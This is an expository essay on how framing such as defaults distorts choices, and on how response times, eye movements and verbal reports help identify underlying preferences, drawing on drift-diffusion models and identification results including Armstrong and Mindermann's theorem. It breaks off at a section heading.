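# Using response times, eye movements and verbal reports to identify how choices are distorted

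## Why choices alone do not show how they are distorted

People often choose differently when the same options are presented differently. More employees join a pension plan when the employer enrols them automatically than when they have to sign up. People also judge a public health measure differently when it is described in terms of lives saved rather than deaths. Anyone who infers people's preferences from their choices, such as an economist judging a policy or a company training an AI system on human judgements, has to decide how much of each choice came from the person's wishes and how much from the presentation.

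Neoclassical economists avoided the question by defining a preference for A over B as choosing A when B was also available. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) describes how that view has loosened. Many economists now accept that a preference can be something other than a choice, and that *non-choice data* can help to identify it. Non-choice data are anything recorded about a decision other than the option picked, such as how long it took, where the person looked, or what reasons they gave.

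A *frame* is a feature of the presentation that does not change what the options are. Examples in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) include the default (the option that takes effect if the person does nothing), the order of the options, and the features that a display makes salient. A feature counts as a frame only if it is irrelevant to what the person wants. Someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer shows no framing effect, because the season changes how good each one is.

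A *choice distortion* is a process that makes choices depart from what the person prefers. A frame, such as which option is the default, can shift choices without distorting them. If leaving the default takes an hour of paperwork, a person may sensibly decide that the better option isn't worth the hour. Goldin and Reck, in *Optimal defaults with normative ambiguity*, study a planner who sees a default effect but does not know whether it comes from a preference that matters for welfare or from a mistake. They find that the planner must know which it is to decide whether to keep the number of people who leave the default small or push people to choose actively.

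To say how far a frame shifts choices, one needs a model of choice. The usual one starts from *utility*, a number that stands for how much a person wants an option. In the *Bradley–Terry model* the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two utilities:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

When u(A) − u(B) is 0, the chance of choosing A is 50%. It rises to 70% when the difference is 0.85 and to 84% when the difference is 1.69. The model is easier to handle in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B), because the log-odds equal u(A) − u(B).

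Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard derivation for any number of options. Each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock that the person feels but the observer does not see, and the person chooses the option with the largest total. If the shocks follow an extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities follow the logistic formula. Rawat and Rust also point out that these probabilities determine only the differences between utilities. Adding ten to every option's utility, for example, would not change anyone's choice.

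The level of utility is therefore not *identified*. A quantity is identified if no two values of it predict the same data. This is essentially the definition in Lewbel's (2018) *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the term's many uses in econometrics. Identification depends on what an observer could learn from unlimited data of a given kind, so a larger sample does not help when a quantity is not identified.

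Some failures of identification are harmless. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) studies how AI systems learn a reward function (a score for behaviour) from human comparisons. It calls a preference model identifiable if infinite comparisons would yield a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. By this standard, failing to recover a constant is harmless, but the failures described below would not be.

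### One default effect, three explanations

Suppose that people are randomly assigned to see either A or B as the default, and that 70% choose A when A is the default and 30% when B is. Suppose also that the sample is large enough to ignore sampling error. Here are three ways those numbers could arise.

1. Opinion is evenly balanced, so u(A) − u(B) = 0. The default adds 0.85 to the log-odds of whichever option has it. Call this the even push.
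2. 40% of people take whatever is the default. The other 60% ignore it and split evenly. A gets 40 + 30 = 70% as the default and 30% otherwise. Call this the default-taker model.
3. Choices with A as the default are undistorted, so A really is better, by 0.85. Making B the default shifts the log-odds by −1.69, to −0.85 (the figures are rounded). Call this the one-sided push.

Each model reproduces both percentages exactly, so no measure of fit to the choices can rank them. But they imply different things about what people want. A and B are equally good on average in the even-push and default-taker models, while in the one-sided-push model A is better and would get 70% of choices if there were no distortion.

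The true difference in utility between A and B is d, the push that A gets from being the default is a, and the push that B gets is b. The data give only two equations for these three unknowns, d + a = 0.85 and d − b = −0.85. Any value of d fits if a = 0.85 − d and b = 0.85 + d. Assuming equal pushes gives d = 0, so neither option is better. Assuming a = 0 gives d = 0.85, so A is better, and assuming b = 0 gives d = −0.85, so B is better. The conclusion about preferences therefore depends on an assumption about the distortion, which nobody observed.

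The default-taker model also cannot establish what the whole population prefers. It implies that the options are equal only because the 60% who choose for themselves split evenly between them. The other 40% take the default, so their choices do not show what they prefer. If all of them would prefer A on reflection, then 70% of the population prefers A.

Goldin and Reck work out what can be concluded without guessing. If making an option the default never drives anyone away from it, the share who prefer A lies between the two observed shares, here 30% and 70%. Without that assumption, the range for these numbers is 0 to 100%, because 70% of people might always take the default and 30% always reject it. That would produce the observed percentages, but nobody would choose the same option in both frames, so nobody's choice would be evidence of a preference.

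The two pushes were applied to a model whose noise had a known shape, which made the observer's task easier. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) stress in *Time Will Tell* that without an assumption about the noise, choices reveal nothing about preferences, even when there is no frame. Suppose A's momentary advantage over B is +1 on 70% of occasions and −4 on the other 30%. A is chosen 70% of the time, but its average advantage is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so B has the higher utility. The logistic formula rules out such lopsided noise by assumption, and choices alone cannot be used to check that assumption because utility cannot be observed directly.

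### How much this matters with real choices

The example is contrived in one respect, because its symmetry makes the even push and the default-takers give the same result. Real data are less tidy. Goldin and Reck use records from a large American firm that switched its pension plan from opt-in to automatic enrolment in April 1998. The share of new employees who took part was 49.1% under opt-in and 85.9% under automatic enrolment.

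The same three models give different results for these figures. An even push in log-odds implies that about 71% of employees prefer to enrol. The default-taker model implies 77.7%, if those who follow the default have the same preferences as the rest. A one-sided push gives 49.1% or 85.9%, depending on which of the two regimes is assumed to be undistorted. Goldin and Reck's own estimates vary similarly with the assumptions, and every row of the table after the first assumes that nobody rejects an option because it is the default.

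| Assumption | Employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| The default may push people in either direction | 35.0% to 100% |
| The default drives nobody away from itself | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| Those who resist the default are at least as keen to enrol as those who follow it | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| Both groups have the same preferences | 77.7% |
| Both groups have the same preferences among people of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
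| People follow the default when they have little at stake | 69.2% |

A pension planner can tolerate this spread. Unless the default drives some people away, close to a majority want to enrol, and the point estimates are all above two thirds. The 70/30 case is not reassuring, because its range runs from a clear majority for B to a clear majority for A.

Goldin and Reck also acknowledge a limit that applies to every row. A method that compares choices across frames cannot detect a mistake that people make under all of them. They treat people who choose the same way under both defaults as choosing what they prefer, so an employee who stays out of the plan under both because retirement feels far away would be counted as not wanting a pension.

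The obvious remedy is to observe choices with no frame at all, which is sometimes possible. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) reanalyse an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Szech in which about 600 people said whether they intended to be vaccinated against COVID-19. The share who declined was 34.2% when the preset answer was "no appointment", 30.3% when it was an existing appointment, and 33.5% when there was no preset answer. Averaging the two default groups predicts 32.3% for the neutral group, and Goldin and Reck's formula for consistent choosers predicts 31.5%. The neutral group's actual share was closer to the 34.2% in the "no appointment" group, which is roughly the one-sided pattern.

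That result is weak evidence, because with around 200 people per group, gaps of this size could easily be chance. When Benkert and colleagues redrew the two default groups at random 5,000 times, the neutral share fell between the two default shares in only 2,743 of the draws. A neutral frame is also often unavailable, because some option has to come first in a list and something has to happen to people who never reply.

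### Armstrong and Mindermann's general result

The default example has two options and two frames, but even a record of behaviour across thousands of situations would not determine both the preferences and the distortion. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" models a person as a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases. It assumes the observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour.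 The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

That planner is absurd as a theory of anyone, but preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem, and most of the paper explains why. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair, and they give three pairs with very short programs. In the first, the person wants nothing and acts by rote. In the second, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do whatever they in fact do. In the third, the person wants the opposite and always picks the worst action. Any pair that fits the behaviour has to generate it, so no such pair can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour, and these three add almost nothing to that description.

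If we take a sensible account of a person, flip the sign of every value in the reward function, and make the planner seek low reward instead of high, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly longer. In the default example, "A is better by 0.85, and people lean toward what they like" becomes "B is better by 0.85, and people lean toward what they dislike". Everyone would reject the second reading, but on grounds other than the choices.

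The parts of this argument differ in strength. The theorem is beyond dispute. The claims about short programs rest on the mild condition that operations like flipping a sign take little code in the chosen programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann use examples to support the conjecture that a realistic account of a person must be longer than the absurd ones. For example, a faithful description of anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on what people will pay) would have to explain why the pull seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the case against relying on simplicity does not depend on it, because the sign-flipped pair is already about as simple as the sensible one.

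Identifying how choices are distorted also requires *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as approximately rational, and observing behaviour cannot supply these. People evidently have some, since they judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree.

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour make such assumptions too, usually by fixing the planner in advance. They often choose Boltzmann rationality, the same logistic formula, in which better actions are more likely in a fixed proportion. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) illustrates how much the results depend on this choice. If researchers assume only that a person's average regret shrinks with experience, they can infer the person's favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how the other actions rank. Assuming Boltzmann rationality lets them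 recover the whole reward function within stated error bounds. The paper concedes that people do not fit this assumption, since a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action.

Another option is to fix part of the reward. Rawat and Rust describe the common practice of assuming that the value of one "anchor" action in each situation is known. If the assumed value is wrong, the model still fits behaviour perfectly, but its predictions for a changed environment may be inaccurate.

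Knowing how a person's preferences lead to their choices, including any bias, helps an observer infer those preferences only to the extent that different preferences lead to different behaviour. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) takes it that behaviour plus a correct account of the irrationality is enough to deduce preferences, which is too optimistic as a general rule. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines people whose impatience changes with the delay, so that they might take a smaller sum today over a larger one tomorrow, yet wait the extra day if both sums were a year off. Even when the form of this bias is known, their behaviour does not reveal enough about the reward function to find the policy that is best for them.

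### When other data help

That last condition also applies to non-choice data, since the definition of identification stays the same when there are more kinds of observations. When two models predict the same choices under every frame, an extra measurement can separate them only if they predict different values of it or a different joint pattern of measurement and choice.

Response times can distinguish the two models in the 70/30 example, although choices alone cannot. Suppose that default-takers click within a second without reading, while everyone else needs several seconds to weigh the options. With A as the default, the default-taker model then predicts that 40 of every 70 choices of A are very quick and that no choice of B is. If everyone weighs the options, the even-push model predicts no such cluster of quick choices.

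Response times can help distinguish the models only because each model now includes a claim about time. If a model makes no specific claim about time, they no longer help. Someone who thinks a default shifts choices evenly toward the preset answer could argue that accepting it saves a click and is therefore quicker for everyone. This is possible in the vaccination experiment, where participants could submit the preset answer without first clicking on anything. A model that can fit any response time or pattern of gaze cannot be tested by measuring them.

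Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem extends in the same way. If the planner produces response times, eye movements and verbal reports along with actions, there is again a planner that ignores the reward and reproduces the entire record. Researchers therefore still need assumptions when they use non-choice data, but they can replace one assumption with another that is easier to check. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, for instance, drop all assumptions about the shape of the noise in utility and assume instead that people decide faster when the difference in utility is larger. Experimenters can test that assumption on questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger. The drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary, specifies how choices and response times are related. Echenique and colleagues note that it reduces to the logistic formula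 when one ignores the times.

The kinds of data differ a good deal in how much money and effort they require. Response times take almost none to collect. Echenique and colleagues observe that even experiments not designed to study timing leave time stamps from which response times can be recovered, and that technology companies already collect such data at large scale. The harder task is telling whether a slow response reflects a hard decision, a slow reader or an interruption. Benkert and colleagues correct for personal speed by comparing each response with a baseline, such as the time the same person takes to answer a demographic question.

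Recording eye movements requires a camera or a dedicated tracker, calibration for each participant, and consent to being filmed, so they are much harder to gather from thousands of people at home. A think-aloud report (what a person says while deciding) requires only a recorder, but someone has to transcribe the speech and sort it into categories. A short reason typed along with the choice takes less work to process, but it still adds work for the participant in every comparison.

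## What response times reveal about preferences

Response times are evidence about preferences because people take longer over close choices. Psychologists first measured this on questions with right answers, such as which of two numbers is larger. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues list studies that found the same pattern for favourite colours, gambles, and choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later.

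This is odd to an economist, because people spend the most time on the choices where they have the least to lose. The usual explanation is that they do not know beforehand how close a choice is, and discovering that two options are about equally good takes longer than noticing that one is clearly better.

### The drift-diffusion model

The *drift-diffusion model* makes this explanation precise. A person choosing between A and B accumulates evidence in a running total that starts at 0. They choose A if the total reaches the *boundary* at +b and B if it reaches the one at −b. The total changes by an average of v per unit of time. This *drift* is positive when A is the better option, and economists usually interpret it as the difference in utility. The total also varies randomly, with a variance of 1 per unit of time, so it sometimes reaches the wrong boundary first. A higher b represents more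 caution, because the person needs more evidence before choosing.

Echenique and colleagues give formulas for the chance of choosing A and for the average time:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

average time = (b/v) × tanh(bv)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. As v approaches 0, the average time approaches b². With b = 1, the formulas give these values:

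| Drift v | Chance of choosing A | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |

A drift of 2 moves the evidence almost straight to the boundary. Reaching it takes about twice as long with no drift, because only random noise moves the evidence.

The formula for choices is the Bradley–Terry formula with 2bv in place of the utility difference. Choices therefore reveal only the product of drift and boundary, which mixes strength of preference with caution. Suppose one person has b = 1 and v = 0.5, while another has b = 2 and v = 0.25. Both choose A 73% of the time, and we could not tell them apart however many more choices between A and B we observed. But the first person takes 0.92 time units on average, while the more cautious one takes 3.70.

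We can recover both quantities by scoring each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. The average score is tanh(bv), and dividing it by the average response time gives v/b. Both people have an average score of 0.46, so bv is 0.5 for each, but v/b is 0.5 for the quick person and 0.125 for the cautious one. Multiplying bv by v/b gives v², so v is 0.5 for the quick person and 0.25 for the cautious one.

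The difference matters when circumstances change. If a deadline forced the cautious person to lower b from 2 to 1, that person would choose A only 62% of the time. Someone who had looked only at the earlier choices would have expected 73%.

Comparing two people in this way assumes that their evidence is equally noisy. If the drift, the boundary and the size of the noise all doubled, every choice and response time would stay the same, so the data show drift and caution only relative to noise. Response times cannot rule out that the cautious person above has the same drift as the quick one, 0.5, but with twice the noise and a boundary of 4.

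### Estimating drift and caution from data

Fitting the whole model to data can be laborious, because the formula for the distribution of times is an infinite sum. Echenique and colleagues propose a shortcut that needs only the ratio of average score to average time. For a choice with score z and time t, the expression

t × g² / 2 − z × g

is smallest when g = z/t. Averaged over many repetitions of the same choice, it is smallest when g equals the average score divided by the average time, which in the drift-diffusion model is v/b. The analyst writes g as a function of the options' features, such as the amount of money and the delay, and looks for the weights on those features that minimise the average. An ordinary logistic regression on the choices estimates bv, and the two results together give both the drift and the boundary.

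The shortcut still works if the starting point varies randomly around the centre, but it may not if the starting point consistently favours one response. When drift depends linearly on the features, the expected squared error in the estimated drift falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of choices.

Echenique and colleagues tried this on an experiment by Amasino and colleagues in which 100 people each made about 141 choices between some money immediately and ten dollars later. They fitted a separate model for each person to the first 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so. The drift-diffusion model got 6.3% of these wrong when they fitted it to choices and response times, and 7.5% when they fitted it to choices alone. A rival model, in which each option has its own accumulator and the first to finish determines the choice, got 12.2% wrong.

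Adding response times improves the model's predictions slightly, by about half a choice per person. The estimates of patience changed more, with nearly 90% of people appearing more patient once the model used their times. Echenique and colleagues trust these estimates more because the model with times predicts better, but no evidence outside the data confirms that people really were more patient.

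They also report that 95% of response times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted average. This suggests that the predicted spread is too wide, because under the drift-diffusion model only about 83% of times would fall in that range when the two options are equally good.

### A theorem that does without assumptions about the noise

The drift-diffusion model's exact answers depend on exact assumptions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2021) proved that response times can sometimes reveal which option a person prefers under much weaker assumptions.

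Suppose that each time a person faces A and B, they feel a momentary advantage x of A over B. Its average is u(A) − u(B), and its distribution can have any shape as long as it has no gaps. The person picks A when x is positive and B when it is negative. The response time depends only on the size of x, and a larger size makes the response faster. The rule that links size to time is the same for both options and can be unknown.

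Let p be the share of choices that go to A. Let F_A(t) be the share of those choices that the person has made by time t, and F_B(t) the same for choices of B. The theorem is:

If (1 − p) × F_B(t) ≤ p × F_A(t) for every t, then u(A) ≥ u(B).

If the inequality is strict at some t, the preference is also strict. In terms of counts, if the person has chosen A at least as often as B by every possible deadline, then they prefer A on average. This condition can hold even if choices of B are somewhat faster. If the person chooses A 60% of the time, F_B can be up to 1.5 times as large as F_A.

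The proof is short. Larger advantages lead to faster responses, so the choices made by time t are exactly those in which the size of x was at least some cutoff m. This makes p × F_A(t) the chance that x is at least m, and (1 − p) × F_B(t) the chance that x is −m or lower. The condition therefore means that an advantage of at least m for A is no less likely than one of at least m for B, and this holds for every m. The average of x can be written as

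average of x = ∫ [P(x ≥ m) − P(x ≤ −m)] dm, for m from 0 to infinity.

The quantity in brackets is never negative, so neither is the average, and the average is u(A) − u(B).

This deals with the lopsided noise that made choices uninformative in the earlier example, where A's advantage was +1 on 70% of occasions and −4 on the rest. B's advantage of 4 leads to faster responses than A's advantage of 1, so only choices of B would be made before the earliest deadlines. The condition for inferring a preference for A therefore fails, and nobody would wrongly conclude that the person prefers A.

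Such noise is plausible when a person's taste for risk varies. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues consider such a person choosing between a safe payment of 1 and a gamble that pays 20 with a chance of one in 20. The person takes the safe payment 60% of the time, yet the gamble has the higher average utility. Its utility is up to 2.31 higher than the safe payment's when the person feels bold and at most 0.83 lower when the person feels cautious. Assuming symmetric noise would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the person prefers the safe payment. If response times followed the theorem's rule, about half of the choices of the gamble would be faster than any choice of the safe payment, so the condition for the safe payment would fail.

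The theorem does not identify the option that is really better in either example. By a late enough deadline, every choice has been made, and the condition then requires A to have at least half of them. The theorem can therefore confirm that the option chosen more often is better or leave the question open, but it can never show that the option chosen less often is better.

This caution rules out no valid inferences when the usual models are right. The condition always holds for the better option if the noise is symmetric or the drift-diffusion model generated the data. It holds less often in practice. Benkert and colleagues report that slightly more than 60% of choices in Clithero's snack experiment meet it.

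The theorem is weakest in assuming that the same rule links advantage to time for both options. Suppose that choosing B takes an extra click. In the example of +1 and −4, the added delay, if long enough, would put A ahead at every deadline, and applying the theorem would give the wrong option. Researchers cannot detect this problem from data on a single pair because, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove, any pattern of choices and times for one pair fits some version of their model.

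### Intransitive preferences

Economists have long argued over people who choose a over b, b over c, and then c over a. Such people may have *intransitive* preferences, which run in a circle, or their choices may be noisy. For example, someone might be equally likely to be in any of three moods, ranking the options a, b, c in the first, b, c, a in the second and c, a, b in the third. This person would choose a over b two thirds of the time, and likewise b over c and c over a, even though their ranking in each mood is consistent.

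Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use the theorem to separate the two explanations. They replace the difference u(A) − u(B) with a strength of preference that can take any value for each pair, and so need not come from a consistent ranking. The proof still works because it does not depend on the average being a difference of utilities. If the condition holds for every pair in a circle, noise of the kind the theorem allows cannot explain the circle.

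They apply this to two earlier experiments with simple lotteries, each with one prize and a probability of winning it. Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro varied the display and the time limit, while Kalenscher and colleagues put people in a brain scanner and gave them four seconds per choice. A "cycle" in the table is a set of lotteries compared in a loop, whether or not the choices among them are consistent.

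| | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 30 |
| Repetitions of each pair | 12 in each of four conditions | 20 |
| Choices for which times reveal a preference | 57% | 77% |
| Cycles in which times reveal every preference | 21% | 54% |
| Intransitive share of those cycles | 19% | 14% |
| Share of apparent violations that times confirm | 19% | 40% |

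The last row covers cycles that look intransitive from the choice shares alone. Response times confirm only a minority of these, and the rest could be real or noise. In the confirmed cases, a person often gives up a little of the prize several times, each time for a slightly better chance of winning, and then returns to the first option by accepting a much worse chance of a much larger prize.

These results show that response times can address a question that choices alone had left open, but the percentages are less certain than the theorem. The theorem concerns true probabilities, whereas the experiments had only 12 or 20 repetitions per pair and condition. Someone indifferent among three lotteries would show a circular majority by chance about a quarter of the time, and with so few repetitions the condition on response times could also sometimes hold by chance.

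### Ranking people who all chose alike

The theorem needs many repetitions of the same choice. In *Revealed strength of preference*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) investigate how much can be learned from a single choice. They offered 61 people a coin flip to win $12 or lose $7.50. Someone who is risk-neutral apart from disliking losses would be indifferent between accepting and rejecting the bet if a dollar lost counted 1.6 times as much as a dollar gained. This weight on losses measures *loss aversion*.

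Forty-four people turned down the coin flip. Because they all made the same choice, that choice alone can't be used to rank them by loss aversion. But those who refused faster should be further from indifference, and so more loss-averse. Konovalov and Krajbich compared this ranking by response time with estimates of loss aversion based on all 30 choices that each person made, and found a rank correlation of 0.43. The correlation was 0.41 among the 17 people who accepted, but with a group that small it could be due to chance (p = 0.1).

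They repeated the exercise with other data, using between four and ten questions that most people answered in the same way and keeping only the people who gave the majority's answer. The correlations between response times and the estimates from all choices were:

- 0.50 for loss aversion, among 19 people
- 0.59 for impatience, among 25 people
- 0.50 for dislike of having less than someone else, among 26 people
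- 0.84 for dislike of having more than someone else, among 20 people

Response times can even replace choice data. A single response time shows how far a person is from indifference, but not which option they prefer. The experimenter can find out by raising the delayed sum in a second question. A patient person then finds the choice easier and answers faster, while an impatient person answers more slowly.

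For longer series of questions, Konovalov and Krajbich take the slowest tenth of each person's responses, work out what preference would make the person indifferent in each of those questions, and average the results. These estimates had correlations of 0.44 to 0.71 with estimates from choices, compared with 0.36 to 0.57 for estimates from fitting the drift-diffusion model to the times alone, assuming the same caution for everyone. The simpler method probably does better because very slow responses occur almost only near indifference, while quick ones occur at any strength of preference.

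Slow choices are also less stable. When people were asked twice whether they wanted money now or later, their first choice took a median of 1.36 seconds if they later reversed it and 1.17 seconds if they repeated it. For choices between gambles, the medians were 2.36 and 1.4 seconds.

A single response time is still not a good measure of one person's preferences. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in rank, but it is enough to sort a group roughly when the choices themselves provide no information.

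### Predicting new choices

Response times can also help predict choices between options that a person has never compared. Suppose someone usually prefers both A and B to a third option, C. That is consistent with preferring A to B or B to A. But if they choose A over C quickly and B over C slowly, they probably prefer A to C by a wider margin, and so prefer A to B.

Both choices and response times vary from trial to trial, so "quickly" needs a definition. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer use the time by which A has been chosen in half of all trials against C, counting the trials that C won in the total. In half of the trials, A's momentary advantage is at least as large as the one that produces this response time, so the time corresponds to the median advantage. An earlier time means a larger median. If the noise is symmetric, the median equals the average, and comparing the times for A and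 B against C shows which of the two has the higher utility.

The relevant percentile of response times depends on how often each option is chosen. If A is chosen over C in 90% of trials, it is the 56th percentile of the times for choosing A. If B is chosen over C in only 60%, it is the 83rd percentile of the times for choosing B. Comparing average times instead could give the wrong answer.

In Clithero's experiment, 31 people chose among 17 snacks. The method used their comparisons with one reference snack to predict their other choices, and about 80% of its predictions were correct, against about 74% for a standard logistic model. Benkert and colleagues show that accuracy was about 65% for pairs where consistency alone did not determine a prediction and the method relied entirely on response times.

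In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani applied the method to the two lottery experiments in the table above. The method correctly predicted 76% of new choices in the larger experiment and 72% in the smaller one. Standard models of risky choice, which assume a particular formula for utility and a particular kind of noise, correctly predicted at most 60% and 59%.

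The gap should not be credited entirely to response times, because the method also drops the formula for utility, and a wrong formula could explain much of the standard models' poor performance. The method's advantage disappeared when Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani predicted how *often* people would choose each lottery, which required the further assumption that the noise has the same shape for every pair. Its average error was then 21 percentage points in the larger experiment and 26 in the smaller one, compared with 14 and 19 for the best standard model.

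### When the link between time and value is only partly known

All these methods assume something about how response times depend on the strength of preference. Benkert and colleagues work out in general what each assumption lets an analyst infer. Suppose first that the analyst knows exactly which response time corresponds to each momentary advantage of one option over the other. The share of people who have chosen A by a given time is then the share for whom A's advantage exceeds a known size. The analyst can repeat this for every time and for both options to recover the whole distribution of advantages.

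Nobody knows the exact link, and an analyst who guesses it will recover a stretched or squeezed version of the true distribution. Only some properties of a distribution survive any amount of stretching. But if the true link could differ from the guess only by a certain kind of stretching, any property that survives all stretching of that kind will be true of the real distribution if it is true of the recovered one.

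| What the analyst knows about the link | What response times can then show |
|---|---|
| Faster means a larger advantage, and the link may differ between the two options | Whether the distribution has gaps, but not the sign of its average |
| The link is the same for both options | That the average favours A, if A is never behind at any deadline |
| The link is the same for two groups or two pairs of options | Which has the higher median |
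| Everything except the units in which advantage is measured | Whether the average favours A or B |
| Everything | The whole distribution |

The second row corresponds to the 2021 theorem, and the third to the method for predicting new choices. That method does not need Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer's assumption that the link is the same for both options within a pair.

The framework can also be used when an assumption is doubtful. For example, some pairs may be easier to compare than others, so people respond to them faster even when the difference in utility is the same. An analyst can then try several links between utility difference and response time, varying them by plausible amounts, and accept only the conclusions that hold under all of them. When predicting new choices, the analyst would trust a prediction only if the gap between the two response times is large.

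Benkert and colleagues checked this on the snack data. As they limited the analysis to larger and larger gaps, the accuracy of predictions based only on response times rose from 65% to 100%. They take this as a sign that the link varies between pairs. But larger gaps should also go with larger differences in utility, which make preferences easier to predict anyway. Their best evidence against that explanation is that accuracy did not rise with the gap for pairs that could be predicted from consistency alone.

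### Reading, key presses and personal speed

A recorded response time includes the time a person takes to read the options and press a key, as well as the time they take to decide. This *non-decision time* can distort estimates of preference. Take the quick person from the earlier example, with b = 1 and v = 0.5, and add half a time unit for reading and pressing. The average time rises from 0.92 to 1.42. An analyst who ignored the extra time would estimate a drift of 0.40 and a boundary of 1.24, making the person look more cautious and less sure of what they want.

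The standard remedy is to estimate non-decision time along with drift and caution, which takes a lot of data. When Konovalov and Krajbich tried to estimate all three for each person from response times alone, they had to exclude 16 of the 39 people in the experiment on impatience because the estimates reached the limit of the permitted range.

The 2021 theorem is less sensitive to added response time. Adding the same half unit to every response delays choices of A and B equally, so whichever option was ahead at each deadline remains ahead. That order can change when the extra time differs between the options, for instance because one has a longer description.

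Random variation in reading time can lead us to infer the wrong preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if the condition holds for the true decision times, it still holds after independent noise is added to them. But it can also hold for the noisy times when it fails for the true ones. If the noise is so large that choices of A and B appear equally fast, the condition only requires that A be chosen at least half the time. In the example of +1 and −4, we would then conclude that A is better, although B is. Using poorly measured times therefore brings back the assumption about noise in utility that the theorem was meant to avoid, and the data would not reveal the problem.

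Differences in personal speed matter most when a study compares people, as in the ranking by loss aversion. A slow reader who firmly rejects the coin flip can look like someone who nearly accepted it. In the baseline correction of Benkert and colleagues, a response time is the product of three factors: the effect of the person's strength of preference, their general speed, and noise. The response time is divided by the time the same person takes to answer an unrelated question, which depends on their general speed but not on the preference, so general speed cancels out. If one person takes 10 seconds to choose and 8 for the unrelated question, and another takes 5 and 4, both have a ratio of 1.25.

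The correction removes differences in general speed but adds noise from the unrelated question. Benkert and colleagues therefore use the corrected times to test whether the data contradict a hypothesis about preferences, not to prove it. The correction also works only if general speed affects both questions in the same proportion. Someone who reads quickly but agonises over money would still appear closer to indifference than they are.

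Practice, complexity and the size of the stakes also affect response times. In the coin-flip experiment, later questions depended on earlier answers and brought people closer to indifference. This should have slowed them down, but practice was speeding them up at the same time. Konovalov and Krajbich left those data out when they estimated preferences from response times alone.

They also point out that a slow response may come from someone who has no clear preference, or from someone who is thinking carefully and will end up quite sure. Most of the choices they studied took between one and three seconds, and the link between slowness and indifference may be weaker in decisions that people reason through for minutes.

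## Using response times to tell one distortion from another

Response times can help show how a frame changes a choice, as well as which option a person prefers. Suppose again that 70% of people choose A when A is the default. The default may have made A look better, perhaps because people took it as a recommendation. Or it may have made them lean toward A before they considered either option, without changing their view of the options.

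The drift-diffusion model represents these two effects with different parameters. A *valuation bias* distorts how people weigh the options, which changes the drift. A *response bias* is a tendency to favor one response regardless of what the options are worth, and it moves the *starting point*, where evidence begins to accumulate. Someone who starts above 0 needs less evidence to choose A than to choose B.

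Set the boundaries at +1 and −1. A drift of 0.42 from a start at 0 leads to A in 70% of choices. So does a drift of zero from a start at 0.4, because random movement alone then reaches A's boundary first with a chance of (1 + 0.4)/2. The choices are the same, but the times are not:

| | Drift 0.42, start 0 | Drift 0, start 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing A | 70% | 70% |
| Average time for A | 0.94 | 0.68 |
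| Average time for B | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| Share choosing A among responses at time 0.25 | 70% | 91% |
| Share choosing A among responses at time 1 | 70% | 53% |

With a central start, the drift makes A more likely but no faster than B, so the odds of A against B are e^(2bv) at every response time. With no drift and a start at 0.4, the evidence begins 0.6 from A and 1.4 from B, so nearly all of the quickest responses are for A. People who are still undecided after a while split almost evenly, because the starting point hardly affects their choice by then.

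Taking more care would also affect choices differently in the two cases. If the boundaries moved out to +2 and −2, the share choosing A would rise to 84% with the drift of 0.42. It would fall to 60% with the start at 0.4, because a fixed head start matters less over a longer distance.

The second case passes the 2021 test for a revealed preference, although the person is indifferent. At every deadline, more people have chosen A than B, so an analyst would conclude that A is better. The analyst would draw the same conclusion even about someone who mildly prefers B, with a drift of −0.2, because from a start at 0.4 that person would choose A 61% of the time and still pass. A response bias violates the theorem's assumption that the same rule links advantage to time for both options.

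Response times from a single frame cannot show whether a drift of 0.42 reflects a preference or a valuation bias, so the analyst has to compare drifts across frames. If the drift is 0.42 when A is the default and −0.42 when B is, the default has changed how people weigh the options. But, as with the one-sided push, the shift of 0.84 does not show which frame distorts the drift, or whether both do.

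### Buying and selling the same lottery ticket

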